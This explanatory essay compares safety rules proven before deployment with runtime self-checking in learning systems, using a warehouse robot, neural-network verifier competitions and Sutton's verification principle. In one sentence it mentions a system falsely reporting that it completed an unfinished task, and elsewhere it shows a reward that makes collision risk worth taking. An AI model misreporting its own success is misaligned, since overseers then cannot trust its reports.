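# Verifying learning systems: safety rules fixed before deployment or self-checking at runtime

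## What is checked, when, and by whom

Verifying a learning system means checking whether a system that acquires its behaviour from data or experience does what people require of it. Ordinary software is easier to check because programmers write its rules and other programmers can read them. Training a learning system usually produces a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, and in some systems those numbers keep changing after release. People outside the system can test it or prove things about it before deployment. The system can also compare its own predictions and results with what happens while it runs, and engineers can add a separate component to monitor the running system and intervene.

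A delivery robot in a warehouse must cross an aisle that forklifts use to reach the shelves. Crossing takes two time steps, so an aisle that is clear when the robot sets off may have a forklift in it one step later. The robot must deliver its parcels without a collision.

### The agent and its policy

The robot is an agent, which means it receives observations and selects actions. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the forklifts. Its policy is the mapping from its observations to its actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal definition, a function π that assigns to each state s and action a the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes a in s. A state describes the situation at one moment. Here it might include the robot's position and the positions and speeds of the nearest forklifts. At the edge of the aisle, the robot can wait or go, and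 a very simple policy would be to go whenever no forklift is within ten metres.

Reinforcement learning obtains a policy by trial and error. At each time step, the agent selects an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent is trained to maximise its return, the reward accumulated over a whole run, so it can accept a small loss now for a gain later. The value function gives the value of each state under a policy, which *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) defines as the expected return from starting in that state and following that policy.

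Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) illustrate the difference between reward and value with a grid in which every step earns −0.04 and the run ends with either +1 or −1. Suppose the warehouse robot earns +1 for a delivery on the far side of the aisle, −1 for a collision, and the same −0.04 per step. If it waits one step, after which the aisle is certain to be clear, and then crosses, the run takes three steps and returns 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If it sets off at once and has a probability p of a collision on the second step, the expected return is (1 − p) − p − 0.08, or 0.92 − 2p. Setting off at once has the higher value whenever p is below 0.02, so the best policy under this reward can run a risk of almost 2 per cent of hitting a forklift to save one time step. Raising the penalty for a collision from 1 to 100 lowers the threshold to about 0.0004, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Someone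 who wants a rule against collisions has to write it separately and check the policy against it.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep changing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the common practice "train-then-fix". Developers train a policy on simulations, self-play or human demonstrations, then stop the learning and deploy the policy, which stays fixed while in use. If its performance falls too far, they retrain it. Examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks (experimental fusion reactors).

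Other systems keep learning while in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a policy and collecting the data for the next one takes an hour and a half to two hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system for matching drivers to riders that updates its value estimates from the results of its own matches. Lyft's engineers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the worldwide release, they alternated between policies in live service and compared the results.

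The line between frozen and learning systems is less sharp than these cases suggest. Behdin and colleagues, who want far more systems to keep learning, accept that periodic retraining is also a way of learning and differs from continual learning in what triggers an update. A Cursor Tab policy stays fixed between releases, so an outside test that took an hour could in principle cover every release. A proof that took a week would always be finished after the policy had been replaced. The usefulness of a check therefore depends largely on how long it takes compared with how long the policy stays in use.

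Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) formalise the distinction in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define a learning rule as a function that picks one policy from a given set after each history, which is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like a single member of that set, and a continual learner never reaches such a point. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the set chosen, and they prove that for any agent there are infinitely many sets whose members it can be seen as switching between. They also see no real difference between an agent and a policy, since even a learner, taken as a whole, is one function from histories to actions. A verifier can therefore check either the robot's current policy or the whole learner, including its update rule. Checking the learner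 is harder because it covers every policy the robot might come to have.

Agents built on foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data) fit neither label well. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts them with a program that keeps a computer cluster in order by applying known corrections, following a policy that a developer wrote in advance. A foundation-model agent may have all its parameters frozen and still compose a new course of action for each goal it receives. Told to get a parcel to a certain shelf before noon, it might work out a route round the aisle that no tester had considered. Foster grants that the underlying model is a fixed function while it runs, but argues that the particular plan does not exist before release, so anyone checking in advance has to check a "policy generator" instead of a policy.

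### Specifications, and two kinds of requirement

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "The robot and a forklift never occupy the same part of the aisle at the same time step." Anyone with a record of the positions can check whether this rule held, whereas "Be careful around forklifts" is too vague to check.

The checker also needs an environment model, which is a description of the surroundings that a proof or prediction relies on. For the aisle, it might include the assumption that no forklift moves more than three metres in one time step. In *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) distinguish validation from verification in the strict sense. In validation, testers find no failure under a range of disturbances, or find that failures are rare enough. Strict verification is a proof of safety under all disturbances.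 Both require a specification and a model of the disturbances. In its wider sense, "verification" covers tests as well as proofs.

Computer scientists classify requirements by how they can be violated. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a progress property, called liveness in logic, requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

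P is a safety property if every run outside P reaches a point after which no continuation can repair it. Formally, for every run σ outside P there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β, still give a run outside P. P is a progress property if every finite run α has some continuation β that puts the combined run αβ inside P.

"The robot never collides with a forklift" is a safety property, since nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. "Every parcel eventually reaches its shelf" is a progress property. A robot that has stood at the edge of the aisle for an hour may still cross and deliver its parcel, so no finite record can show that the requirement was violated. Adding a deadline, as in "Every parcel reaches its shelf within 200 time steps", formally makes it a safety property, because any violation can be detected by step 201.

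Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a progress property. The warehouse requirement splits into "no collision" and "the parcel arrives", which need different proofs. A prover establishes the safety part by finding a condition that rules out collisions, holds at the start, and still holds after every possible step. The progress part requires finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of moves left before delivery.

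It is easy to satisfy one half at the expense of the other. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things remarks, and a robot that never leaves its bay will never hit a forklift. (The remark needs a small correction for deadlines, which an idle robot does break.)

The safety rules of an AI system are mostly safety properties, such as not entering the aisle when a forklift is near or not exceeding a certain speed. A system that checks its own progress checks progress properties, such as whether the parcel is closer to its shelf than before and whether it will get there. The two approaches therefore often check different things. A robot proven never to collide may still deliver no parcels, and one that correctly reports a delivery may have come close to a forklift on the way. This division is only rough, because outsiders can measure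 how many parcels arrive in a trial, and a robot can check its own distance from a forklift. Systems can also check what they know, such as a prediction that a crossing takes two time steps. That prediction is neither a safety property nor a progress property, but a proof of either kind of property may rely on it.

### When the check happens and who performs it

When a learning system is checked and who checks it are separate choices. Discussions of the subject tend to equate checking before deployment with checking by outsiders, and checking at runtime with checking by the system itself, but all four combinations occur.

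| | People or tools outside the system | The system itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Engineers prove that the policy never sends the robot into the aisle when a forklift could arrive within two time steps. | In simulation, the robot compares its predicted crossing times with the simulated ones and trains until they agree. |
| **At runtime** | A separate controller reads sensors in the aisle and blocks "go" when a forklift is too near. | The robot predicts a crossing of two time steps, measures three, and corrects its prediction. |

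Pre-deployment verification belongs in the upper left cell, since people or tools outside the system check it against a specification before it goes into use. Self-verification belongs in the lower right, since the system checks its own knowledge, progress or results during operation. The lower left includes outside monitors, which are separate components that watch the running system and may block or replace its actions. It also includes Lyft's live experiments, in which people did the checking.

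TD-Gammon belongs in the upper right cell because all its checking of itself came before use. It assessed and improved its own method of scoring positions during self-play, and its developer then froze it for competition. The chess machine Deep Blue belongs mostly in the lower right, because during a game it confirmed each choice of move by searching through the positions that could follow. *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, uses both programs as examples but notes that Deep Blue could not assess its function for scoring positions, which people had tuned. A system can thus verify itself at one level and depend on outsiders at another.

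### Three positions

The first position is that no learning system should be deployed until outsiders have verified that it meets explicit safety rules.

Self-checking at runtime makes the system responsible for verification. Sutton (2001) reasoned that if designers are not to be responsible for ensuring that an AI's knowledge is correct, the AI must be able to do this itself. In an essay the following day, he stated this as a "Verification Principle", under which an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it is able to check that knowledge without outside help.

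Supporters of the third position rely on an outside monitor. Foster recommends a version for agents that compose their plans at runtime. In this version, a small trusted mechanism stops unsafe actions whatever the agent proposes.

Supporters of the three approaches disagree about evidence. A common complaint is that rules checked in advance need extensive data and fail once the environment changes. It is an open question how far that is true and whether the other two approaches avoid these problems. Supporters also disagree about what still holds after a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the evidence and those in which the system now works. Another dispute is whether to trust a system's judgment of its own work, since it may report false success, claiming to have completed a task that the state of the world shows to be incomplete. They also disagree about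 what each approach can guarantee and how much of the checking outsiders such as regulators can see.

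## The case for safety rules verified before deployment

Supporters of pre-deployment verification argue that where an error can injure or kill, someone independent of the system must rule it out before the system comes near anyone it could hurt. They also want the rules written so that other people can read and dispute them. A forklift driver who reads "The robot enters the aisle only when the nearest forklift is at least three cells away" can object that three is too few, but could not find a rule to dispute by reading a neural network's weights.

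Fulton and Platzer (2018) hold a strict version of this view in *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery). They expect the developers of a safety-critical system to model it mathematically and write a computer-checked proof that the control software keeps it out of unsafe states. They think self-driving cars have become too complex for testing alone to establish their safety. The proof must cover every disturbance the model permits, however rare, because even one with a probability of 5 per cent may occur at some point during a long drive.

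### The rule and the model of the surroundings

The first step is to turn the rule into a formula. For the warehouse, the formula might require that the robot and the forklifts occupy different cells in every reachable state. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the rule can limit a probability. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, give the example of a rule that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps must be at most 0.01. That limit is a human choice, and other people can demand a lower one.

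The prover also needs an environment model. Fulton and Platzer work through the case of a car at position p, travelling at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at position o. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. A disturbance can add up to d to the car's acceleration at any moment, and the model assumes that d is smaller than B. The car may always brake. It may accelerate only if

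o − (p + vT + (A + d)T²/2) > (v + (A + d)T)² / 2(B − d).

The left side is the gap left after the car accelerates for the whole interval, and the right side is the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose v is 10 metres per second, A is 2, B is 5, d is 1 and T is one second. The car would cover 11.5 metres, reach 13 metres per second and need another 21.1 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 32.6 metres ahead.

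The proof depends on one condition, that the gap to the obstacle exceeds the braking distance. The model assumes it holds at the start. Braking keeps it true, as does accelerating when the inequality above holds, so the car never reaches the obstacle. No algorithm can find such a proof for every controller and every set of equations, so people usually have to guide the proof software.

### The warehouse proof

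In a simpler version of the same argument, the aisle is a row of cells, each three metres long. A forklift's distance is the number of cells it would have to move to reach the cell the robot crosses, so the distance is 0 when the forklift is in that cell. A forklift moves at most one cell per time step. The robot takes two time steps to cross and enters only when the nearest forklift is at distance 3 or more.

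The forklift is at distance 2 or more after the first step and at distance 1 or more after the second, when the crossing ends, so it never shares a cell with the robot. Waiting is also safe, because the robot waits at the edge, outside the aisle. Every crossing starts from the edge under the same rule, so the argument holds for any number of crossings.

A model checker is a program that gets the same result by examining every state a model can reach. It starts from the permitted initial states, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. If it reaches a forbidden state, it returns the path that led there as a counterexample. In an aisle where the forklift's distance ranges from 0 to 19, the robot can be at the edge, one step into its crossing or at the end of it, which gives 60 combinations. The checker reaches 57 of them, and the three it never reaches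 include both collision states. If the engineers lower the entry distance to 2, the checker returns a counterexample in which the forklift moves from 2 to 1 to 0 and collides with the robot on the second step.

The proof is short, but it uses more assumptions than its statement suggests:

- No forklift ever moves more than one cell per time step, and none enters the aisle from the side within three cells of the crossing.
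- The robot never takes more than two steps to cross. It does not stall, skid or stop for a dropped parcel.
- The sensors detect every forklift, never overstate its distance, and give a reading that is still current when the robot sets off.
- The policy never chooses "go" when the reading is below 3, and it does not change after the check.
- A forklift with its load fits inside one cell, and so does the robot.
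- Forklifts keep to the aisle, so the robot is safe at the edge and on the far side.
- The robot's computer and motors carry out the policy that the prover analysed.

These numbers leave no margin for error. If the robot needs three steps to cross, a forklift that starts at distance 3 can be at distance 0 when the crossing ends. If forklifts can move two cells per step, it can reach the crossing on the second step. In general, if the crossing takes k steps and forklifts move at most m cells per step, the entry distance must be at least km + 1.

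The proof uses no record of past crossings, which counts against the objection that rules checked in advance need extensive data. Its assumptions do need evidence, so somebody has to time the robot, measure the forklifts and test the sensors. The proof covers only collisions, not delays. If a forklift is parked two cells from the crossing, a robot following the rule will wait for as long as the forklift stays there.

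Model checking takes more computation as the model grows. A checker that tracked the position of every forklift would have to handle up to 9.6 million states with five forklifts and about 31 trillion with ten. Tracking only the nearest forklift keeps the number at 60. This simplification, called an abstraction, is sound here because the distance to the nearest forklift can also shrink by only one cell per step. Most learned policies have no such convenient abstraction. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*), and a robot whose position varies continuously has infinitely many.

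### Proving what a neural network will output

The policy is a neural network, so engineers can use a different kind of tool, a verifier, to check the assumption that it never chooses "go" below distance 3. They specify a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that every input in X gives an output in Y. For the robot, X would contain all readings with a forklift nearer than three cells, and Y all outputs in which "wait" scores higher than "go". The verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample or stop without an answer. If it proves the property, engineers can use the arithmetic above to extend the result from one decision to a whole crossing.

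Each node of a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Standard solvers handle the sums easily, but *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty of verification to the activation functions, since each ReLU splits the problem into two cases. A naive exact method may have to examine 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so all known algorithms can take a very long time in the worst case.

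Relaxed methods are faster because they carry ranges of values through the network instead of separate cases. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that adds them. The rule requires y to stay below 1.5. An exact method works out that y equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so y is at most 1 and the rule holds. A relaxed method computes only that each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. This bound is correct but loose, because it does not account for the two nodes never being large at once. It can't prove the rule, and there is no counterexample to disprove it, so the method returns "unknown". The leading tools combine the two approaches by computing ranges, then splitting the problem and recomputing where the ranges are too loose. Splitting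 this example at x = 0 gives a bound of 1 on each half, which proves the rule.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, delays the splitting and often avoids it. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Among other things, they proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never advise it when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. The runs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

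Those networks are now an easy test. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, research groups submit tools that the organisers run on common problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, often in about two seconds. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 sets of problems in the main track, which grew to 24 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 per cent. However, the competing teams had chosen these sets by vote, so the figure may overstate how well the tools perform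 in general.

| Queries in 2026 | Parameters per network | Number | Share that α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety conditions for controllers, over the whole state space | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Indoor objects seen from a slightly moved camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
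| Generated images of a vehicle at a set distance | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, as the small transformers were hard to verify and the largest network in the table was not. The transformers' designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classified about 60 per cent of images correctly. The designers had also removed the easy queries. Another set, of 60 queries on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, was also selected for difficulty. It deliberately included queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the tool settled 63 per cent of the set. On 60,000 unselected queries about the same classifiers, it ran out of time on only 5 per cent.

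The high scores need to be interpreted as carefully as the low ones. The camera queries cover movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof for one of them is very little evidence of how a warehouse robot will behave when it bumps over a cable. The controller queries are more relevant to the robot because they cover every state within set bounds and include the system's motion, but those systems have only two to six state variables. Landers and Doryab point out that an agent calls its network at every time step, which makes verification harder than for a classifier that gives one answer per image.

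A robot that uses a camera raises another problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a forklift nearer than three cells. The fifth row of the table shows one way around this. A second network generates images of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier analyses the two networks together. The set X can then be defined by just a range of distances and four numbers for other variation in the scene. The proof holds for the images that the generator can produce, but whether the real camera ever produces other images is an empirical question.

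Conversational systems are even further from being verified. The closest the 2026 competition came was 1,080 queries about small classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters, that sort sentences after a language model has turned them into numbers. One of these classifiers has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The tools settled all the queries and found counterexamples to 662, but they did not verify the language model itself.

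Verifiers also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT and 58 from another, nnenum, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, had none and came second. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That could be a real advance, but ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and this set can hardly expose a false proof because its designers had removed most queries with counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require a certificate with each proof, so that a separate program can check it.

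### Searching for failures in simulation

When engineers can't prove that a policy follows a safety rule, they can search for failures instead. They run the policy in a simulator from many starting points and steer the search towards situations that look dangerous or unfamiliar. A failure shows that the policy breaks the rule, at least in the simulator. Finding no failures doesn't prove that the policy is safe, though it is some evidence if a competent team searched widely.

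Le and colleagues combined this with model checking. They grouped the states in recorded runs of a policy into clusters and built a graph of how the policy moves between them. They then used Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance, to search the graph for violations. The targeted search came next, starting from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and following the policy from there. Five models, trained to recognise familiar situations, measured how unusual each state was. When a state looked too familiar, the search pushed it towards regions where the policy's value estimates fitted badly.

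They tested the method on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes, with each search limited to 100 runs. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The targeted search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of two other search methods. In the dosing task, one of the other methods, DRLFuzz, found the most (100), but the failures it found were much closer to the recorded data. DRLFuzz also found a more varied set of failures in both navigation tasks.

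These results suggest that model checking can be unreliable when the model is poor. The graph matched the policy's choice of action in over 83 per cent of its clusters in Navigation2, but only 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent in dosing. When Le and colleagues added a shield that overrode risky actions, Storm found no violations in the two navigation tasks, while the search still found 63 and 57. An engineer who relied on Storm alone would have passed both systems. A poor graph could also cause false alarms, because it might contain a dangerous path that the policy never takes.

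Some of the 94 violations found by the search may be false alarms, or situations the robot would never reach. The published algorithm counts a state as a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, and the search has altered some of those states. Le and colleagues also guarantee that their method misses a violation with a probability of at most δ. This guarantee assumes that the graph covers every unsafe run or flags its starting point as risky, that the risk estimate is accurate everywhere, and that the five models fail to recognise unfamiliar states at a rate of at most δ. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with their own remark that the graph may omit critical transitions. I would put more weight on the individual failures, which an engineer can replay and inspect, than on the guarantee.

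### Keeping the proof relevant

A proof about forklifts that move one cell per step does not apply to a warehouse with faster ones. Engineers therefore declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may operate. The robot's domain could be one named aisle with a dry floor, forklifts with speed limiters, loads no wider than a cell, no side entrances near the crossing and no people on foot. Outside these conditions, the robot stays in its bay or a person takes over.

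Engineers can then enforce or inspect most of the assumptions in the warehouse proof. A speed limiter enforces the first, and a daily timed crossing can catch a worn motor before it makes the second false. If the warehouse buys forklifts that move two cells per step, the formula gives a new entry distance of 5. The engineers still have to verify the policy against the new rule, and perhaps retrain it, but they know which part of the proof has failed and how to repair it. They could not have learned this from a good record of past deliveries.

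The method works only if somebody notices when a condition no longer holds. Fulton and Platzer's theorem about learned controllers holds as long as the equations describing the surroundings are accurate, and they use a runtime monitor to detect inaccuracies. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude from a series of workshops that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. They ask developers to state how sensitive the argument is to changes in that context. They also doubt that clear boundaries are possible for many autonomous systems, whose surroundings can change abruptly and may include adversaries. Nobody controls who drives on a public street the way a warehouse manager controls who drives in the aisle, so a domain narrow enough for a proof may be too narrow to be useful.

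### When the rules are wrong

The most obvious objection is that the rule may be wrong even if the proof is correct. The warehouse rule forbids the robot and a forklift to share a cell, but it permits the robot to finish its crossing one cell ahead of a moving forklift, whose driver may brake hard and drop the load. It also does not mention people. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck for verification. According to Landers and Doryab, part of the problem is that people use neural networks because they cannot define the task exactly, so they have no complete definition of correct behaviour to check the networks against.

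ACAS Xu shows how easily a list of rules can be incomplete. For years, researchers checked its networks against the same ten properties. The 2026 competition added 50 queries about monotonicity, which typically requires an output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Earlier competitions could not check this because the older specification format could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network. Four of the five participating tools found counterexamples to all 50 queries. Ladner and colleagues do not describe these queries, so it is unclear whether an aviation engineer would call the counterexamples dangerous.

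Supporters reply that an incomplete rule still excludes the errors it covers. A robot that provably never shares a cell with a forklift is safer than one without that proof, even if dropped loads remain a risk. They can also argue that a written rule is easier to correct than an unwritten one. The driver who had to brake can point to the missing clause, and the engineers can add a minimum gap and rerun the check. Counterexamples also help with correction, because someone has to decide, for each of the 47 failures in the ACAS Xu queries, whether the network or the rule is at fault.

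Doing without written rules does not remove the problem either. A reward is also a statement of what people want, and the warehouse robot's reward made a collision risk of almost 2 per cent worth taking to save one time step. A system that checks its own results needs a standard of success, which can be wrong in the same way and can be harder for outsiders to see.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of writing rules down, but less so of relying on them alone. Disputing a rule works well for mistakes that a reader can spot, but does little about hazards that nobody has thought of. A proof may also make people less inclined to look for those hazards. Failure search helps only partly, because it too needs a rule that defines failure, though an engineer watching the simulated runs may notice a near miss that no rule forbids.

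## The case for systems that verify themselves

Rules and proofs need upkeep. For one warehouse aisle, engineers can time the robot every day, inspect the forklifts' speed limiters and redo the proof when faster forklifts arrive. A robot that serves a whole building relies on thousands of smaller facts, such as how long each corridor takes, which doors stick and when the loading bay is busy. Many of these will change before anyone checks them. But the robot uses the corridors all day and can compare what it predicted with what happened. Supporters of self-verification argue that nobody else can check so much so often.

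### Knowledge that people have to maintain

Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, applied this argument to AI as a whole. His Verification Principle holds that a system can maintain only the knowledge it can check itself, and part of his evidence came from chess. Many early programmers told their machines what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were so many kinds of position that the programmers kept adding advice, the rules interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs needed constant repair. These programs lost out to ones that search. A search program works out the positions that could follow a move and scores them, so nobody has to tell it that the move is good.

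Deep Blue checked its moves in this way, but it didn't check the human-tuned function that scored the positions where its search stopped, or its rules for what each move does to the board. Leaving those rules unchecked is harmless in chess, where programmers can enter the consequences of every legal move exactly. They can't do this elsewhere. Sutton's examples are whether a colleague will be in her office when he brings her a bagel, and how long it will take him to drive to work. A warehouse robot that searches for the best route similarly depends on an entry that lists a crossing as taking two time steps.

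TD-Gammon could assess its own scoring function because the score of a backgammon position predicts the game's result. On average, each score should match the score one move later and, at the end of the game, the result. Self-play supplied as many of these comparisons as the program needed, and no person had to label positions as good or bad.

Sutton concluded that as long as people have to find and correct a system's errors, its knowledge will stay brittle, unreliable and no larger than people can monitor and understand. One system he criticized was CYC, a huge database of everyday facts that people enter by hand. Such a database may contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but it has no way of checking whether the sentence is true.

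In his note of the previous day, Sutton acknowledged that the alternative takes more work. Writing down that there is a book on the table takes one line, while specifying what a robot would see and feel if it picked the book up takes far more. He also separated the procedure for doing something from the verifier that checks whether it worked. A robot may have a good routine for recognising doorways and still learn nothing when it can't get through one, because no part of it registers the failure and corrects the recogniser. His example of a verifier is a test for chairs, in which a robot tries to sit down and measures whether it succeeded. The robot can use this test to check and improve its own recogniser of things to sit on.

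A sturdy table would pass that test too. The robot has verified that the object is something it can sit on, which is close to what people mean by "chair" but not the same. Sutton accepted that such a system's representations might differ from other people's. Such a difference is a real loss for a forklift driver who wants to dispute a rule.

Large language models count against the part of his claim about size, since they hold far more knowledge than any person could monitor and acquired it without anything like a sitting test. The part about reliability has held up better. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he has more recently described discovery as a cycle of variation, evaluation and selective retention. In his view, ordinary generative models produce plenty of variation but do not evaluate their output at runtime,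 so they cannot identify which of their new ideas are good. He exempts systems that add an evaluation step, including the Go program AlphaGo, AlphaProof in mathematics and the programming agent Claude Code.

Much of the evaluation in these systems relies on something people built or agreed on beforehand, such as the rules of Go, a proof checker or a set of software tests. The Decoder also notes that it is unclear how far the approach extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests. Such systems don't need a person to judge each result, but they still need a standard of success. Without one, a language-model agent that reviews its own work can rely only on its own judgment.

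### Predictions that check themselves

A system can test a prediction about something it can measure by comparing the prediction with the measurement. In *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, a thesis he wrote as Sutton's student, White (2015) set out to express a robot's knowledge as a very large number of such predictions. Each one concerns a signal the robot can sense, a way of behaving, and a condition that ends the prediction. A typical example is "If I keep driving forward, how soon will I bump into something?"

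The learner checks a prediction at every time step by means of the temporal-difference error,

δ = c + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where V is the prediction, c is the signal that has just arrived, and γ says how much of the future still counts. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts how many time steps it needs to reach the far side of the aisle. The signal c is 1 for every step, and γ is 1 until the robot arrives and 0 afterwards. The prediction is 2 at the edge and 1 halfway across. After a normal first step, δ is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the wheels then slip and the robot is still halfway across after the second step, δ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The crossing is taking one step longer than predicted, and the robot has this information at once. The warehouse proof rests on the assumption that a crossing never takes more than two steps, so this check is relevant even to people who trust only proofs.

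A single error says little, because it may be bad luck. White's thesis introduced a measure called RUPEE (Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate) to track whether a prediction still has something to learn. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a Good Prediction?*, give the formula as

RUPEE = √|hᵀ · average(δe)|.

Here e records which input features were active recently, the average gives more weight to recent steps, and h is a second set of weights that the learning algorithm maintains anyway to estimate how the error depends on the features. Errors that point in different directions cancel out in the average, while systematic ones remain. If half of all crossings take one step and half take three, for no reason the sensors can detect, a prediction of two is wrong every time. RUPEE will still fall towards zero, because the robot can't improve the prediction with the inputs it has.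 A low value therefore means that learning has nearly finished, not that the prediction is accurate.

RUPEE is most useful for predictions about behaviour the robot is not currently engaged in, because it needs only the data the robot already receives. To test such a prediction directly, the robot would have to stop what it was doing and try the behaviour, which is impractical for hundreds of policies.

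The companion measure, Unexpected Demon Error, tracks surprise by dividing a recent average of the error by a measure of the error's usual spread. ("Demon" is White's name for the part of the program that learns one prediction.) If the spread for crossing times is 0.5 and the recent average error is 0.05, the surprise is 0.1. If a worn motor raises the average error to 1 before the spread grows, the surprise is 2. Ordinary variation has little effect on the ratio, but a change in the floor, the motor or the load raises it quickly. The ratio falls again once the robot has learned the new crossing time.

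White tested these ideas on two wheeled robots, the commercial iRobot Create and a research robot called the Critterbot, which senses distance, light, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields as it moves about a pen. The robots updated thousands of predictions in real time, and RUPEE tracked the progress of thousands of predictions about hundreds of policies. In another experiment, White used Unexpected Demon Error to adapt the robot's behaviour. This is good evidence that a physical machine can check itself continuously. The experiments did not test whether self-checking reduces accidents, though Kearney and colleagues mention later work that detected faults from surprise and physical damage from learning rates.

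### When a low error is misleading

Kearney and colleagues found that a prediction can have a low error and still be useless, a weakness in these checks that matters well beyond robotics. Suppose a forklift blocks the crossing for five time steps in every hundred, and the robot predicts whether it will be blocked at the next step. One predictor repeats the last reading. It is wrong once when the forklift arrives and once when it leaves, so it is right 98 per cent of the time, but it misses every arrival. Another predictor anticipates every arrival and departure but raises three false alarms. It is right only 97 per cent of the time, but unlike the first, it could prevent a collision.

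They demonstrated the same problem in the computer game Minecraft. An agent moved around a square pen and learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One predictor received a reasonable description of what the agent could see and feel, based on 100 pixels of the image and the sense of touch. The other received a single constant input, so its predictions could only reflect whether the agent had been touching a wall recently. Over 250,000 time steps and 30 trials, this useless predictor accumulated less error, as measured by RUPEE.

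The mistake then spread to two further predictions, about touching something after a turn to the left or right, because they used the first prediction as their target. When they relied on the useless predictor, they indicated a wall on the agent's right before it had turned, and a wall on its left as it turned away from one. Their RUPEE values were only slightly worse than those of the sound predictions, so an agent relying on RUPEE would have had little warning.

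Kearney and colleagues proposed that the agent should also look at how it is learning. Their algorithm gives every input feature its own learning rate α, raises the rate when successive corrections point in the same direction, and lowers it when they overshoot. A feature that a sound prediction relies on should end up with a small learning rate and a large weight w, so they computed |w|/α. This ratio separated the useful predictors from the useless ones at both levels, while the learning rates alone had failed to separate the two original touch predictors. The result is promising, but it comes from one simple simulated room, where the researchers already knew which predictor was useless and could compare every prediction with the truth.

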